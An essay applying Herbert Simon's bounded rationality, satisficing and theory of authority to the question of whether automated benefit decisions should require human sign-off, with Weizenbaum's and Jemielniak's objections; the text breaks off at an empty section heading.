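# Bounded rationality and the case for human sign-off on automated decisions

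## What bounded rationality means and what a human sign-off is

Bounded rationality is choice by an agent whose information, computing capacity and time are limited. The American political scientist and economist Herbert Simon developed the idea in the 1940s and 1950s to replace economic theory's assumption of an agent who knows everything and can calculate the best choice. Economists, psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers have built on it since. The idea bears on whether a computer system's decision about who gets a loan or a welfare payment should take effect before a human being has approved it. People who want human approval can point to the machine's limits, while those who think it an empty ritual can point to the limits of the person approving.

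Suppose a benefits office has such a system, and a woman applies for help with her rent. The system reads the form, checks her declared income against tax records, finds it above the threshold and drafts a letter of refusal. The letter waits in a queue until an official opens the file and signs, perhaps without studying it. The refusal becomes the office's decision and takes effect only when the official signs.

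That arrangement is a sign-off, a rule that an automated decision takes effect only when a named person, the reviewer, approves it. The definition is deliberately narrow because offices also involve people in automated decisions in other ways, and an argument for one may not support another. The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

Where the system only gives advice, it contributes a score or a suggestion and the official makes the decision, so nothing is decided or even drafted until the official acts. Under monitoring, the system issues refusals on its own while a supervisor watches and can step in, so every refusal stands if the supervisor does nothing. An appeal comes after the refusal has taken effect, and the claimant has to find out that she can contest it and do so in time. Sign-off resembles advice in that nothing happens without the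 official, but the machine has already composed the whole decision and the official may add only a signature. The line between advice and sign-off can be thin in practice. An official who always adopts the system's suggestion works much like a reviewer, even if the office manual describes the job differently.

The rule requires the reviewer's approval but doesn't specify how carefully they must look, so they can approve a decision after an hour's study or none. Delay is not always safe, either. If a letter granting a claim is left unsigned, the claimant goes without rent money just as they would after a signed refusal.

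### Simon's model of choice

Simon's doubts about the textbook account of choice go back to his 1934–35 study of Milwaukee's public recreation programme, which the school board and the city's public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies agreed on the programme's aims but quarrelled over how to split the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising play. The textbook solution was to move money from one use to the other until the last dollar brought the same return in both. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled that the managers could not do this because nobody could measure how spending affected results. One manager thought of a playground as a patch of green in a grey city, the other as a place where children play with adult guidance, and they had no common unit for comparing the two.

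Simon gave the formal treatment two decades later, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He described the "economic man" of standard theory as someone with ample knowledge of the relevant circumstances, a stable system of preferences, and enough computational skill to find the best available option. He proposed replacing this figure with a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity which "organisms, including man" really possess. The paper does not use the phrase "bounded rationality"; Simon first used it in 1957, as Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) point out in *Simon's bounded rationality*.

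In the model, A is the set of everything the agent could do, and Å is the subset of alternatives the agent considers. For the benefits official, A includes granting the claim, refusing it, granting it for three months, asking for payslips and telephoning the employer, while Å may contain only the options on the screen. S is the set of possible outcomes, and S<sub>a</sub> is the subset that may follow if the agent does a. A payoff function V assigns a value V(s) to each outcome s. Sometimes the agent also has a probability, P<sub>a</sub>(s), that outcome s will follow from act a, and for each act these probabilities add up to one.

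Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the official considers three acts and does not know whether the claimant qualifies for support.

| Act | Payoff if she is eligible | Payoff if she is not |
|---|---|---|
| Grant now | 10 | −6 |
| Refuse now | −20 | 2 |
| Ask for payslips first | 4 | 0 |

Simon listed three "classical" rules for choosing in such a situation. Under the max-min rule, the chooser finds the lowest payoff that might result from each act, then picks the act for which this payoff is highest. In symbols, the chosen act achieves max<sub>a</sub> min<sub>s</sub> V(s), with s ranging over S<sub>a</sub>. The lowest payoffs for the acts in the table are −6, −20 and 0, so an official who follows this rule asks for payslips.

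The probabilistic rule picks the act with the highest expected value, which is the sum of V(s)P<sub>a</sub>(s) over the act's possible outcomes. If four in five such claimants are eligible, granting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 6.8, compared with 3.2 for asking for payslips and −15.6 for refusing, so the official now grants the claim at once.

When the chooser knows the outcome of each act, the certainty rule is to choose the act with the best outcome. An official who knows that the claimant is ineligible compares −6, 2 and 0, and refuses. The same table leads to three different decisions, depending on what the official knows and which rule the official applies.

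Max-min needs no probabilities, but the chooser must still know every possible outcome of each act and what each outcome would be worth. Expected value also requires the probability of each outcome. Certainty requires even more, because the chooser must know exactly what each act will bring about. All three rules require a complete ranking, so that the chooser can say of any two outcomes which is better or that they are equally good. Simon observed that all three also leave no room for unanticipated consequences. The table above takes all of this for granted. It lists the outcomes and gives them values, as if someone had already worked out how many wrongful payments equal one family's eviction.

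Simon objected on empirical grounds, finding "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform these computations, or could perform them, in choices of any complexity. He admitted that he had little evidence for his own proposals either. He based them on introspection and everyday acquaintance with how people choose, which he called "casual empiricism", and allowed that the unconscious might make better decisions than the conscious mind.

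### Satisficing

Simon's alternative begins by simplifying the payoffs. The agent sorts outcomes into satisfactory, with a value of 1, and unsatisfactory, with a value of 0, instead of grading them on a fine scale. (A game may have three values, for a win, a draw and a loss.) The line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory is the aspiration level, a term Simon took from psychology. In his example, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, so an offer above it is satisfactory and an offer below it is not.

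Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 both meet the seller's minimum price, but any sensible seller prefers $25,000. Simon had more than one answer to this objection. The seller may not have both offers at once. When buyers come one at a time, as they often do, he must accept or reject each offer before seeing the next, and a minimum price is just what he needs. Or the two-valued payoff may be a fair approximation to a finer one, because beyond a certain point extra money adds little to the seller's satisfaction.

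With the payoffs sorted, the agent first searches for a set of outcomes, S′, that are all satisfactory, and then for an act whose possible outcomes all lie inside S′. Such an act guarantees a satisfactory result. If the line is zero in the benefits example, the satisfactory outcomes are those worth 10, 2, 4 and 0. Granting might lead to −6 and refusing might lead to −20, so neither passes. Asking for payslips passes because it can lead only to 4 or 0. The official has to know that a wrongful refusal falls below the line, but doesn't need the exact size of the harm or the four-in-five figure.

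Much of the effort the agent saves comes from not examining every act. At the start, the agent may have only a rough idea of which acts lead to which outcomes. It picks out some satisfactory outcomes and gathers information only about the acts that might lead to them. Simon thought chess players choose a move in the middle of a game this way. White has a rough sense of which positions are clearly won, picks a move that seems to lead to one, and then checks Black's possible replies. If a reply spoils the plan, White drops the move and tries another. White is looking for a good move and doesn't have to prove that it is the best.

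Simon tried to measure the gain. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations, or roughly 32 choices at every turn. When he applied his procedure to two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each. He called the estimate rough, and it probably overstates the gain. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953), a draft written two years earlier for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, describes two test cases, apparently the same ones, as chess combinations. A combination is a forcing sequence in which the opponent has few sensible replies, so it is the easiest sort of position to prune. Simon also noted that the saving depends on a player being able to recognise a good share of the positions that really are won.

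Simon named this way of choosing "satisficing" the year after his 1955 paper. It means searching until an option is good enough, then stopping. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than sixty years of research on the idea, reports better evidence for it than Simon had. It describes a 2011 experiment in which Caplin, Dean and Martin paid participants to choose among options whose values they had to work out from strings of positive and negative numbers. Participants examined the options one by one, switched whenever they found a better one, and stopped when an option exceeded some level. A satisficing model fitted this behaviour best. The setting was artificial, but it let the experimenters observe the search itself, not only the final choices.

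Satisficing also works when goals have no common unit, which was the problem in Milwaukee. A person comparing jobs cares about salary, climate and pleasant work, but may not be able to say how much sunshine is worth a thousand dollars. Simon allowed the payoff to be a list of values, one for each goal, with a separate minimum for each. An option is satisfactory if it meets every minimum. A benefits office could likewise require a decision to be lawful, to arrive within thirty days and to rest on documents in the file, without working out how many days of delay are as bad as a missing document.

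There may be no option that passes, or there may be several. In the benefits example, all three acts fail if the line is raised to 5, and both granting and asking for payslips pass if it is lowered to −6. When several options pass, Simon's agent takes the first satisfactory one it finds, so the order of search determines the choice. This is a minor technical point in the 1955 paper, but it has some importance for an office where a machine puts one option, already written up, at the top of the file.

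If no alternative is satisfactory, the agent can lower its aspiration level or widen its search to add new alternatives to Å. The official who finds all three acts unsatisfactory, for example, might think of telephoning the employer. Simon's principle, which he called vague, was that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. He called an agent more persistent the more it widens its search rather than lowering its standards. Whether persistence is worthwhile depends on how much effort searching takes, which he thought agents generally do not know.

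In an appendix, Simon worked out how a fully informed house seller would set the level, meaning the minimum price he will accept. Each day, the best minimum equals the amount he can expect to get by waiting, provided he also sets the best minimums on later days. Suppose each day brings a single offer, either $14,000 or $18,000 with equal chances, and the house must be sold by the third day. On day three the seller takes whatever comes, which is worth $16,000 on average, so on day two he should accept anything above $16,000. If he waits on day one, he has a half chance of getting $18,000 on day two and a half chance of going on to day three. Waiting is therefore worth $17,000, which is the right minimum for day one. The calculation is easy for a seller who knows the odds for each day ahead, but most sellers don't. Simon's ordinary seller starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come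 in until one meets it, without calculating probabilities.

Used-car dealers work in much this way. In a 2016 study described by Artinger and colleagues, Artinger and Gigerenzer found that virtually all dealers in an online market started with a high price, held it for a fixed period, and then cut it by a set amount, repeating this until the car sold. Dealers in densely populated areas with more competitors held each price for a shorter time, which makes sense because they can tell sooner that an unsold car is priced too high. As a result of this pricing method, two nearly identical cars on the same lot can have different prices merely because one has been there longer.

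### Limits relative to an environment

None of this shows that satisficing is a good way to choose. Simon seems at first to have regarded it as a second best, for people who "have not the wits to maximize", a 1957 line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. But how well a limited method works depends on where the agent uses it. Simon's second paper, published in *Psychological Review* in 1956, addressed this by describing a simple organism with several needs to meet in an uncertain world. The organism has very little capacity for planning, but it survives by using a satisficing strategy suited to its surroundings.

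Simon later commented on the result in his autobiography, in a passage reproduced in *Simon's Models of My Life* (Collins, 2012). He wrote that natural selection only requires a creature to be fitter than its losing competitors, not the best possible, so in that sense it satisfices too. *Models of Environment* (Miłkowski, 2016) adds that in the 1956 paper Simon acknowledged a likeness between his account and the robots of Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist whose small wheeled machines steered by light and touch. A device with almost no inner machinery can get around a room quite well if the room suits it.

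Later writers call this fit between a decision rule and the environment in which an agent uses it "ecological rationality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of birds hunting insects. Where insects sit on plants and few are in flight, a bird that picks them off the leaves does better than one that hunts on the wing, but the reverse could be true in the next valley. Artinger and colleagues state more formally that satisficing is typically inferior when the agent knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities, but can be highly effective, sometimes more so than complex methods, when the agent does not.

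How limited a decision-maker is therefore depends on the case and the information available. A system that compares declared income with tax records has hardly any relevant limit when the only question is whether one figure exceeds the other, but it is badly limited when the claimant lost her job last week and the records describe last year. An official who can phone the claimant is worse at comparing figures but better at handling the lost job. Anyone who says that either of them reasons too poorly to decide ought to specify which cases they mean and what information the decision-maker would have.

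The boundary between agent and environment is also unclear. Simon warned that some of an organism's environment may be inside its own body, since its top speed or computing capacity may be among the fixed conditions to which it has to adapt. Researchers still disagree about whether limits on memory belong to the environment or to the agent. This matters in practice for a reviewer. If a manager gives an official four minutes for each file, a limit that the manager can change and the official cannot, the resulting haste could be treated as a limit of the official's mind or of the office.

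### Description, standard and advice

People use the theory in different ways and do not always notice when they switch between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three uses. A descriptive theory explains or predicts what agents decide. A normative theory provides the standard for judging whether they decided well. A prescriptive theory recommends what a particular agent ought to do, which requires both that standard and the facts about what the agent is able to do.

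Arithmetic illustrates the difference. The standard for a correct sum is Peano's axioms, a short list of assumptions from which the truths about whole numbers follow. The axioms do not describe how a child adds, and they would be a poor place to start teaching. A good syllabus for children differs from a good one for adults, and the recommended method for a machine differs again, but the standard of correctness is the same for all three.

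In the benefits office, the remark that officials spend four minutes on a file is descriptive. The principle that a refusal is right only if the claimant fails the legal conditions is normative. "An official must sign every refusal" is a prescription, and it does not follow from the other two statements, even together. Justifying it also requires knowing how a signature affects the accuracy of the decision, or having a reason for wanting one that is unrelated to accuracy.

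Simon meant his model to have normative as well as descriptive uses. He separated the question of how an organism should act, given its limits, from the question of how someone might extend its capacities so that it acts better by the standards of a fuller model. The case for sign-off often concerns the second question, since a reviewer with access to other information extends what the system can do. Simon also wrote that to say one decision procedure is more rational than another, we will usually have to construct a broader criterion that covers both; knowing that each is imperfect is not enough to rank them.

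### From "limited" to "should not decide"

The theory is not specific to human beings. Simon's phrase was "organisms, including man", and the summary at the head of the 1953 draft refers to organisms of limited computational ability without naming a species. A computer is not an organism, but the whole model applies to one, because it too has a set of options it considers, a partial view of the outcomes, and limited time. Simon himself extended the theory to computers. His 1978 lecture refers to the limited computational powers of "men and computers", and in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) held that real-world optimisation is impossible with or without computers.

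Faster computers can solve larger problems, but some problems remain beyond them. Chess has about 10<sup>120</sup> possible games, more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe, and Artinger and colleagues count it among the problems too large for mind or machine to solve exactly. Machines therefore take short cuts too. In Simon's account, a decision-maker can find the best answer for a simplified world or a satisfactory answer for a more realistic one, and neither approach is better in general. Engineers who build a program to sort cases into classes often do some of each. They tune it for the highest accuracy they can get, but on other measures, such as the rate of false alarms or the running time, they require only that it meet a set level, which is in effect an aspiration level.

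Bounded rationality applies to both the system that drafted the refusal and the official who signs it. The system's limited reasoning is therefore not enough to show that a person should have to approve its decisions. If limited reasoning disqualified the system, it would also disqualify the official, the official's manager and the judge who hears the appeal. The fact that officials are tired, hurried and forgetful also doesn't show whether the system should decide alone.

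Comparing the limits of the official and the machine is certainly better than not comparing them, but it may not settle which should decide, because "less limited" may have no single meaning. In 1955 Simon guessed that if a computer and a person sat the same broad intelligence test, each would look like a genius on some parts and a moron on others, and that those parts would differ between them. More importantly, sign-off combines the official and the machine rather than choosing between them, and the pair can be better or worse than either alone.

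Suppose that the system gets five decisions in every hundred wrong, and that an official working alone would get eight wrong. If the official knows things the records omit, corrects three of the system's five mistakes and spoils one correct decision, the two together make only three mistakes. Now suppose that the official would get only two wrong working alone, but signs whatever the system produces. The sign-off then achieves nothing, and all five mistakes remain. The value of requiring sign-off therefore can't be determined from the separate error rates alone. It also depends on how the official behaves when given the system's draft, how much staff time the review takes, how long the claimant has to wait, and what common standard is used to judge the result.

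The authority to refuse a claim comes from a law or an office, and the person who holds it may reason less well than a bystander or a program. Accuracy therefore does not fully settle who may decide, since people do not ordinarily acquire the right to decide a matter by being good at it. A chess grandmaster watching two beginners may see every mistake they make but is still not entitled to move their pieces.

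A case for or against sign-off therefore needs a further premise, and four arguments are meant to supply one. The argument from machine limits is that automated systems fail in ways a person can recognise and correct, so a person should have the last word. The argument from incomplete instructions is that nobody can write down in advance everything they want a system to do, much as an employer hires a secretary before knowing which letters will need typing, so people should keep the right to decide whatever the instructions left open. The argument from reviewers' limits, which counts against sign-off, is that officials with little time and attention will approve drafts without examining the merits, so the rule will produce no scrutiny. The argument from responsibility is that a person who loses her rent support is owed a human who answers for the decision, however well the machine reasons.

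## Simon's own view of authority and of computers that decide

Simon studied public offices, and had a theory of who decides in them, before he built formal models of choice such as the model of the house seller. He later helped write computer programs that solved problems, and speculated about how such programs would affect managers. The two interests were closely related. Mamo (2011), in *Post-Industrial Engineering*, a history of computing and office work, traces artificial intelligence back to attempts to automate the routine decisions of large organisations. People on both sides of the dispute about sign-off can therefore quote Simon on authority and on machines that decide.

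### Authority as acceptance

*The Proverbs of Administration* (Simon, 1946) defines a subordinate as accepting authority when he lets someone else's decision guide his behaviour "irrespective of his own judgment as to the merits of that decision". An official who thinks an income threshold is too low but applies it anyway accepts the authority of whoever set it. If a manager first persuades the official that the threshold is right, the official applies it on their own judgement and isn't accepting authority in Simon's sense.

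The wording is a little different in Simon's first major book, published in 1947 and reissued with new commentaries as *Administrative Behavior, 4th Edition* (Simon, 1997). There the subordinate follows a superior's decision "without independently examining the merits". This subordinate may not have examined the decision at all, whereas the 1946 subordinate may have studied it and disliked it.

Simon thought that subordinates set the limits of authority. They obey orders within a certain range, which he called the "area of acceptance" (or "zone"), and disobey orders outside it. The threat of dismissal widens the area, but so do habit, leadership and a shared purpose, which he considered at least as important. He took this idea more or less from Chester Barnard, a business executive who wrote on management, and in 1951 he built it into a mathematical model of the employment contract.

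Simon's definition of authority depends on what people do, not on their rank, so a subordinate can have authority over a superior. His example is an executive who asks his secretary to decide about some filing cabinets and adopts her recommendation without examining its merits. On that matter, he is accepting her authority. An official who signs a program's draft refusal without examining it is in the same position. The official ranks above the program but has let its output guide the decision. This is usually called rubber-stamping, and by Simon's definition it gives authority over that file to the system that wrote the draft.

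The organisation chart still matters in a dispute. Simon observed that people fall back on the formal lines of authority when they cannot agree and somebody has to end the argument. A sign-off rule gives the official that power over the program, since the letter stays in the queue if the official objects. But an official who doesn't check the letters won't find anything to object to, and so won't use that power.

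### Why limited minds need ready-made premises

Simon thought organisations could not work unless people obeyed without checking. At a burning house, an officer decides whether to use a two-inch hose or an extinguisher, and the firefighter follows the order. Authority of this kind lets the person with the most expertise make each decision. It also coordinates people. If ten friends build a boat and each follows a private plan, the boat will probably leak, and they would do better to share even a mediocre design.

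In the 1946 paper Simon described the individual's rationality as bounded by a "triangle of limits". One side is skill and habit, such as how fast a person thinks or does arithmetic. Another is values and loyalties, since a person may be more loyal to a bureau than to the public it serves. The third is knowledge, both general training and information about the case at hand. He added that these limits can change, and that people who become aware of them may change them. For example, a department that finds its units competing destructively can train staff to notice their own loyalties.

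An organisation works around the limits by supplying its members with "decision premises", Simon's term for the facts and values that go into a decision. A firm launching a product takes a cost estimate from its engineers, a sales forecast from its marketing staff and a warning about patents from its lawyers, and nobody works all of these out again. The benefits official likewise takes the fair rent for that part of town from a table, and relies on a statute for whether the state should help with rent at all. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations*, an online essay on the book, quotes a later chapter in which Simon observed that hardly any decision in an organisation is one person's work, even where one definite person has final responsibility.

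A program that drafts refusals therefore joins a chain of people who already take most of their premises on trust. The office can make decisions only because of that trust, and a reviewer who re-examined every premise would undo it. It is more useful for the office to work out which premises the official may safely take from the program and which need a second look.

Trust can also let a mistake pass through many stages of a decision unnoticed. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* faults Simon for assuming that a decision built from many people's contributions will be coherent, and finds his remarks on review too optimistic given recent failures at Boeing and Purdue Pharma. The criticism seems fair. If the tax agency has merged two people's records, the program can work as designed, and the official and the official's manager can handle the resulting refusal competently, without anyone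 noticing the error.

### Facts, values and a cut-off

Simon divided the premises of a decision into value judgements, which select a final goal, and factual judgements, which concern how to reach it. In his example of a city opening a new street, how long each type of paving lasts is a factual matter. How much weight to give traffic safety against cost, or who should bear the cost, is a matter of value that no study of paving can settle. He makes the same point about reason itself in a passage that Spender (2024) uses as an epigraph in *Simon and Knight*, saying that reasoning cannot begin without a set of "should's" and a set of "is's".

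Suppose a program reports only facts, such as a claimant's earnings last year and her rent. The office can't work out what it ought to do from these facts until someone adds a goal. That doesn't by itself mean a person must approve each result.

Simon's account of offices supports human control over the rules much more strongly than it supports a human signature on each letter. In a public agency the main value premises come from the legislature, and he thought officials could answer for their work only if that was so. A fire chief who decided that parks mattered more than fire engines, and turned the department into a recreation service, would destroy any way of holding him responsible. An official who withheld a signature from every lawful refusal because the threshold seemed harsh would be doing the same on a smaller scale. On this view, people contribute their values when they pass the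 statute and set up the program, perhaps years before a claimant applies.

Simon readily acknowledged that facts and values are harder to separate in practice. Problems do not reach an administrator "carefully wrapped in bundles" with the facts and values already sorted. Someone running a recreation department may never ask how much teenagers' athletics matter compared with activities for adults, but spending most of the budget on athletics still assigns weights to those goals.

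A program can contain such weights too. Take the invented payoffs from the benefits example, and suppose the only choices are to grant or to refuse. If the claimant is eligible, granting beats refusing by 10 − (−20) = 30. If she is not, refusing beats granting by 2 − (−6) = 8. With p as the probability that she is eligible, granting is better whenever 30p > 8(1 − p), or p is above 8/38, about 21%. Now suppose the programmer sets the system to refuse anyone whose probability is below 50%. This seemingly technical setting is right only if a wrongful refusal is exactly as bad as a wrongful payment. The program would refuse a claimant with a 40% chance of being eligible, even though the payoffs in the table favor paying her rent.

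A system that seems to supply only facts may already have settled a question of value, and Simon's distinction between the two gives people a good reason to look for that judgment. They are unlikely to find it by signing refusal letters, because each refusal, read alone, concerns someone who probably wasn't eligible. The error is in the cut-off, so whoever approves the cut-off is best placed to catch it.

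### Decisions with a programme and decisions without

*The New Science of Management Decision* (Simon, 1960) sorts decisions in another way. A decision is "programmed" to the extent that it recurs and the organisation has a definite procedure for it, as with reordering stationery. A decision is "nonprogrammed" to the extent that it is new, has no clear structure, or matters so much that it deserves its own treatment. Simon meant these as the ends of a range, with most decisions somewhere between. "Programmed" does not imply a computer, since a clerk following a rule book also makes programmed decisions.

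Checking last year's income against a threshold is close to the programmed end. A claim from a woman whose employer has gone bankrupt, leaving her pay records with a liquidator and half her wages unpaid, is much further from it. Simon expected computers to make both kinds of decision. They were already taking over routine ones, and he thought programs that search by rules of thumb, as his chess player does, would take on the rest in time. In a 1958 article quoted in *The Impact of Computers on Management*, Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell announced that research would soon bring the computer to "the very core of managerial activity", by which they meant judgement and intuition.

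They were too optimistic about the date. In 1997, Simon conceded that computers had changed executives' decisions only modestly and that organisations were still in the "horseless carriage stage", using new machines for old jobs. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg says he began questioning Simon's view of intuition in *Review of the "New Science of Management Decision"* (Mintzberg, 1977). Simon still held in his 1997 commentary that computers could play an important part, "or sometimes do the whole task", in areas including judging credit risks, investing funds and scheduling factories.

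If machines can in principle do any of this work, who does it has to depend on something other than ability. According to the abstract of RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), as programmers solve the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer depends less on feasibility and more on "the economic and other consequences of the change". RAND's catalogue entry for the paper, numbered P-1708, gives no author, but the paper is almost certainly by Simon and Newell. The bibliography in VŠE's *Herbert Alexander Simon*, a page from the library of the Prague University of Economics and Business, lists a chapter of the same title, published in 1960, as theirs.

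The economic part of the answer rests on comparative advantage, the principle that explains why a country may import goods it could make more cheaply itself. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, argues that Simon's 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation is based on this principle. In Simon's version, as summarised in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage*, people and machines will each do the work at which they are relatively more productive, so both can be fully employed even if one is better at everything.

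In a made-up example, the program can check 1,000 incomes or assess 10 disputed tenancies in an hour, and the official can check 20 incomes or assess 5 tenancies. The program is faster at both jobs, but the office loses 100 income checks for each tenancy the program assesses and only 4 for each one the official assesses. The office therefore gets the most done by giving the tenancies to the official.

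The argument holds only if machine time is scarce. If the office can run a second copy of the program for a few pence, the program can assess tenancies without doing fewer income checks, and the official's advantage disappears unless the official assesses tenancies better. The argument also supports dividing the work between the program and the official, but gives no reason for the official to redo the program's work.

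### What a signature costs in attention

Simon's best-known remark about information is that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." It comes from his 1971 essay *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, and Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reproduces it. The essay opens with a pair of rabbits that Simon's neighbours bought their daughter at Easter. The rabbits multiplied, and a world rich in rabbits is short of lettuce because rabbits eat it. Information uses up attention in the same way.

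Simon drew a rule for designers from this, and *Information and Attention* quotes it from the essay. A computer, or a new unit of staff, eases the demand on everyone else's attention only if it takes in more of the information they used to receive than it gives out. In his words, it must be a system that "listens and thinks more than it speaks". Simon wanted designers to begin with how much information a system would let the organisation keep from other people, and he called their usual starting point, the information it would supply, backwards. He held the same view in *The future of information systems* (Simon, 1997), where he wrote that better systems now depended on conserving attention and not on making more information available.

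Suppose a benefits office receives 300 claims a day, each with a twelve-page file. Officials used to read all 3,600 pages. Now a program reads each file and writes a one-page draft, which goes to an official. If officials read only the drafts, they read 300 pages a day, and the system easily passes Simon's test. But a one-page draft won't reveal that the program misread a payslip on page seven, so officials who read only the draft are accepting the program's account of the file without checking it.

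If the officials do examine it, they read both the file and the draft, which comes to 3,900 pages a day. The office then uses more attention than it did without the program. Officials may read faster with a draft to guide them, but they may also see only what the draft has led them to expect. Under universal sign-off, then, the office saves attention on exactly the pages where its officials have accepted the program's authority, so it cannot have both the full saving and a full check.

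One intermediate arrangement is for the draft to name the one figure on which the refusal depends and the page it came from, so that the official can verify that premise in a minute without checking the others. Another is for the program to issue most decisions itself and send 30 of the 300 to an official with the complete file, a total of 390 pages. The second is closest to what Simon had in mind, since the official doesn't have to read the other 270 files, but it means that no human signs off on those 270 decisions.

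Simon's rule measures only attention. Reading 3,900 pages a day could still be worthwhile if it prevented enough evictions. The result also depends on what people were reading before. If a government starts running automatic checks on claimants whose files nobody used to reopen, even a one-page draft adds to what people have to read.

### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, an early program that held conversations in text, thought a moral question came before calculations of this sort. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that there are things computers ought not to do, whatever they are able to do. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, described it as a book about the immorality of giving computers work that only humans ought to do. A University of St Andrews lecture slide,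 *What computers shouldn't do*, lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among the examples.

Weizenbaum bases his argument on a distinction between deciding and choosing, which Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises. Deciding is computation, and people can eventually write a program for it. Choosing comes from judgement, which includes emotion and other non-mathematical factors. He believed that computers would always lack compassion and wisdom, and that people should therefore never let them make important decisions.

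Put like that, the case rests on a prediction about machines, and anyone who expects machines to acquire something like wisdom can reject it. Weizenbaum made a stronger argument. He accepted that a computer might reach the correct verdict in some court cases, but objected to its giving one even then, because its basis for the verdict would be one that no human being should accept. A person who judges another draws on having lived a human life, and a lower error rate is no substitute for that. No improvement in the machine would answer this objection, but the objection will persuade only people who already think a verdict's worth depends partly on who gives it.

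He also complained that large programs had become incomprehensible. The St Andrews slide uses Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, as an example. Someone can know how the machine works and still not know why it made a particular move. This is a problem for sign-off as well as for automation, because a reviewer can hardly evaluate reasons that nobody can state.

The first reviewers were ambivalent. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who like Buchanan had helped build expert programs at Stanford, called the book a mixture of "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading" in Lederberg (1976), *Weizenbaum book*. Buchanan thought that even readers it did not alarm could use it to sharpen their moral criteria. The list of examples lacks such criteria. "Law cases", for instance, covers both murder trials and parking fines. Comparing an income with a threshold is surely deciding,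 in Weizenbaum's sense, but the same office also has to settle whether to demand repayment from a mother who filled in the wrong box, which looks much more like choosing.

Simon and Weizenbaum differ most deeply over whether one can separate values from the person who holds them. For Simon, compassion would enter a decision as a premise. Lawmakers could write it down, for instance as a rule that the office never reclaims money from people who made honest mistakes, and a clerk or a program could then apply it. Weizenbaum thought the judgement that mattered could not be separated from the person making it. If he is right, signing a program's draft is not enough, because the official would have to choose, which means reading the file with an open mind. His objection is more a reason to keep some decisions away from the program than to have someone countersign them.

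### Which side can claim Simon

Supporters of sign-off can cite some passages in Simon. One reason he gave for having a hierarchy is that it makes those who do the work accountable for their decisions, to a board in a company and to the legislature in a public agency. He thought review should establish whether staff have pursued the organisation's goals efficiently. In 1997 he still considered it a major task of organising to find the positions to which an organisation can "reliably" assign responsibility for its goals and for the constraints on its decisions. He would not have considered an office well run if no identifiable person answered for its refusals.

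Yet the passages closest to the benefits official's situation mostly favour the case against human sign-off. Simon wrote that an organisation can often reduce or drop certain reviews if it trains its staff well enough to need less supervision. A tested program is arguably like a trained subordinate, although Simon did not make that comparison there. He found nothing wrong with the executive who took his secretary's word about the filing cabinets. He listed credit decisions among the tasks a computer might sometimes do entirely, and he did not require that a person approve the result. The 1971 rule also counts against any system that sends all its output to a person.

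Simon's 1946 paper includes a complaint about a health department where "too many matters require review and re-review", with advice to abolish a layer of supervisors. Simon placed it beside an equally plausible recommendation to add supervisors to the same department. He did this to show that the maxims behind the two proposals contradict each other, and that the administrative theory of the day gave managers no way to choose between them. The passage is therefore not an argument against human review, though it may look like one.

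Simon's writings support opponents of a blanket sign-off rule more than its defenders, provided those opponents keep people in charge of the goals and answerable for the results. This is an inference from his arguments, since none of these passages concerns a person countersigning a machine's decisions. He would probably have considered "a human should always approve" another proverb, like "avoid unnecessary steps". In 1946 he called for replacing proverbs with experiments, in which an agency would define its objectives concretely enough to measure, change one arrangement while controlling for the rest, and measure the effect. A benefits office could do that by requiring signatures on a randomly chosen half of its refusals and counting the wrongful ones in each half.

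## The argument that machines are limited too, so a person must have the last word

Defenders of sign-off argue that a program's limits lead to mistakes a person would recognise, so a person should have the last word. The management scholar Jemielniak makes the fullest recent case for the first half of this argument in *The Optimization Trap*. He writes that AI has "merely shifted the boundaries" of rationality, replacing some human limits with machine limits that are harder to see and often harder to deal with.

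He accepts that AI almost certainly calculates better than people do, but he objects that organisations need more than calculation. They have to notice when a case doesn't fit the usual categories, and sometimes ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. The lack of these abilities can be easy to miss in a program that calculates well, because it applies the same rule every time and produces exact figures. For example, a job candidate's score of 73 out of 100 looks like a measurement even when somebody chose the pass mark arbitrarily.

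### Four ways that good calculation can spoil a decision

Jemielniak names four mechanisms. One, "proxy optimisation", happens when an organisation can't easily measure what it wants and has the program optimise something measurable instead. Another, "decontextualisation", happens when the data leave out the part of a case that matters. In an example Jemielniak takes from Virginia Eubanks's research on American welfare systems, an automated system that requires a fixed address turns away homeless people who don't have one, even though they clearly qualify.

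Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes staff less likely to notice such a case. He calls the remaining mechanism the suppression of reflexive judgement. Precise answers discourage people from asking whether the program has the right target, and the organisation gradually stops questioning its own premises.

Jemielniak advises organisations to stop treating AI as "a rationality upgrade", but he doesn't recommend that a person sign every decision. Anyone who uses his paper to defend sign-off also has to assume that the reviewer will put back what the program left out. Automation bias is a reason to doubt that, because an official who defers to the draft won't ask about the missing address.

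### Cost as a stand-in for need

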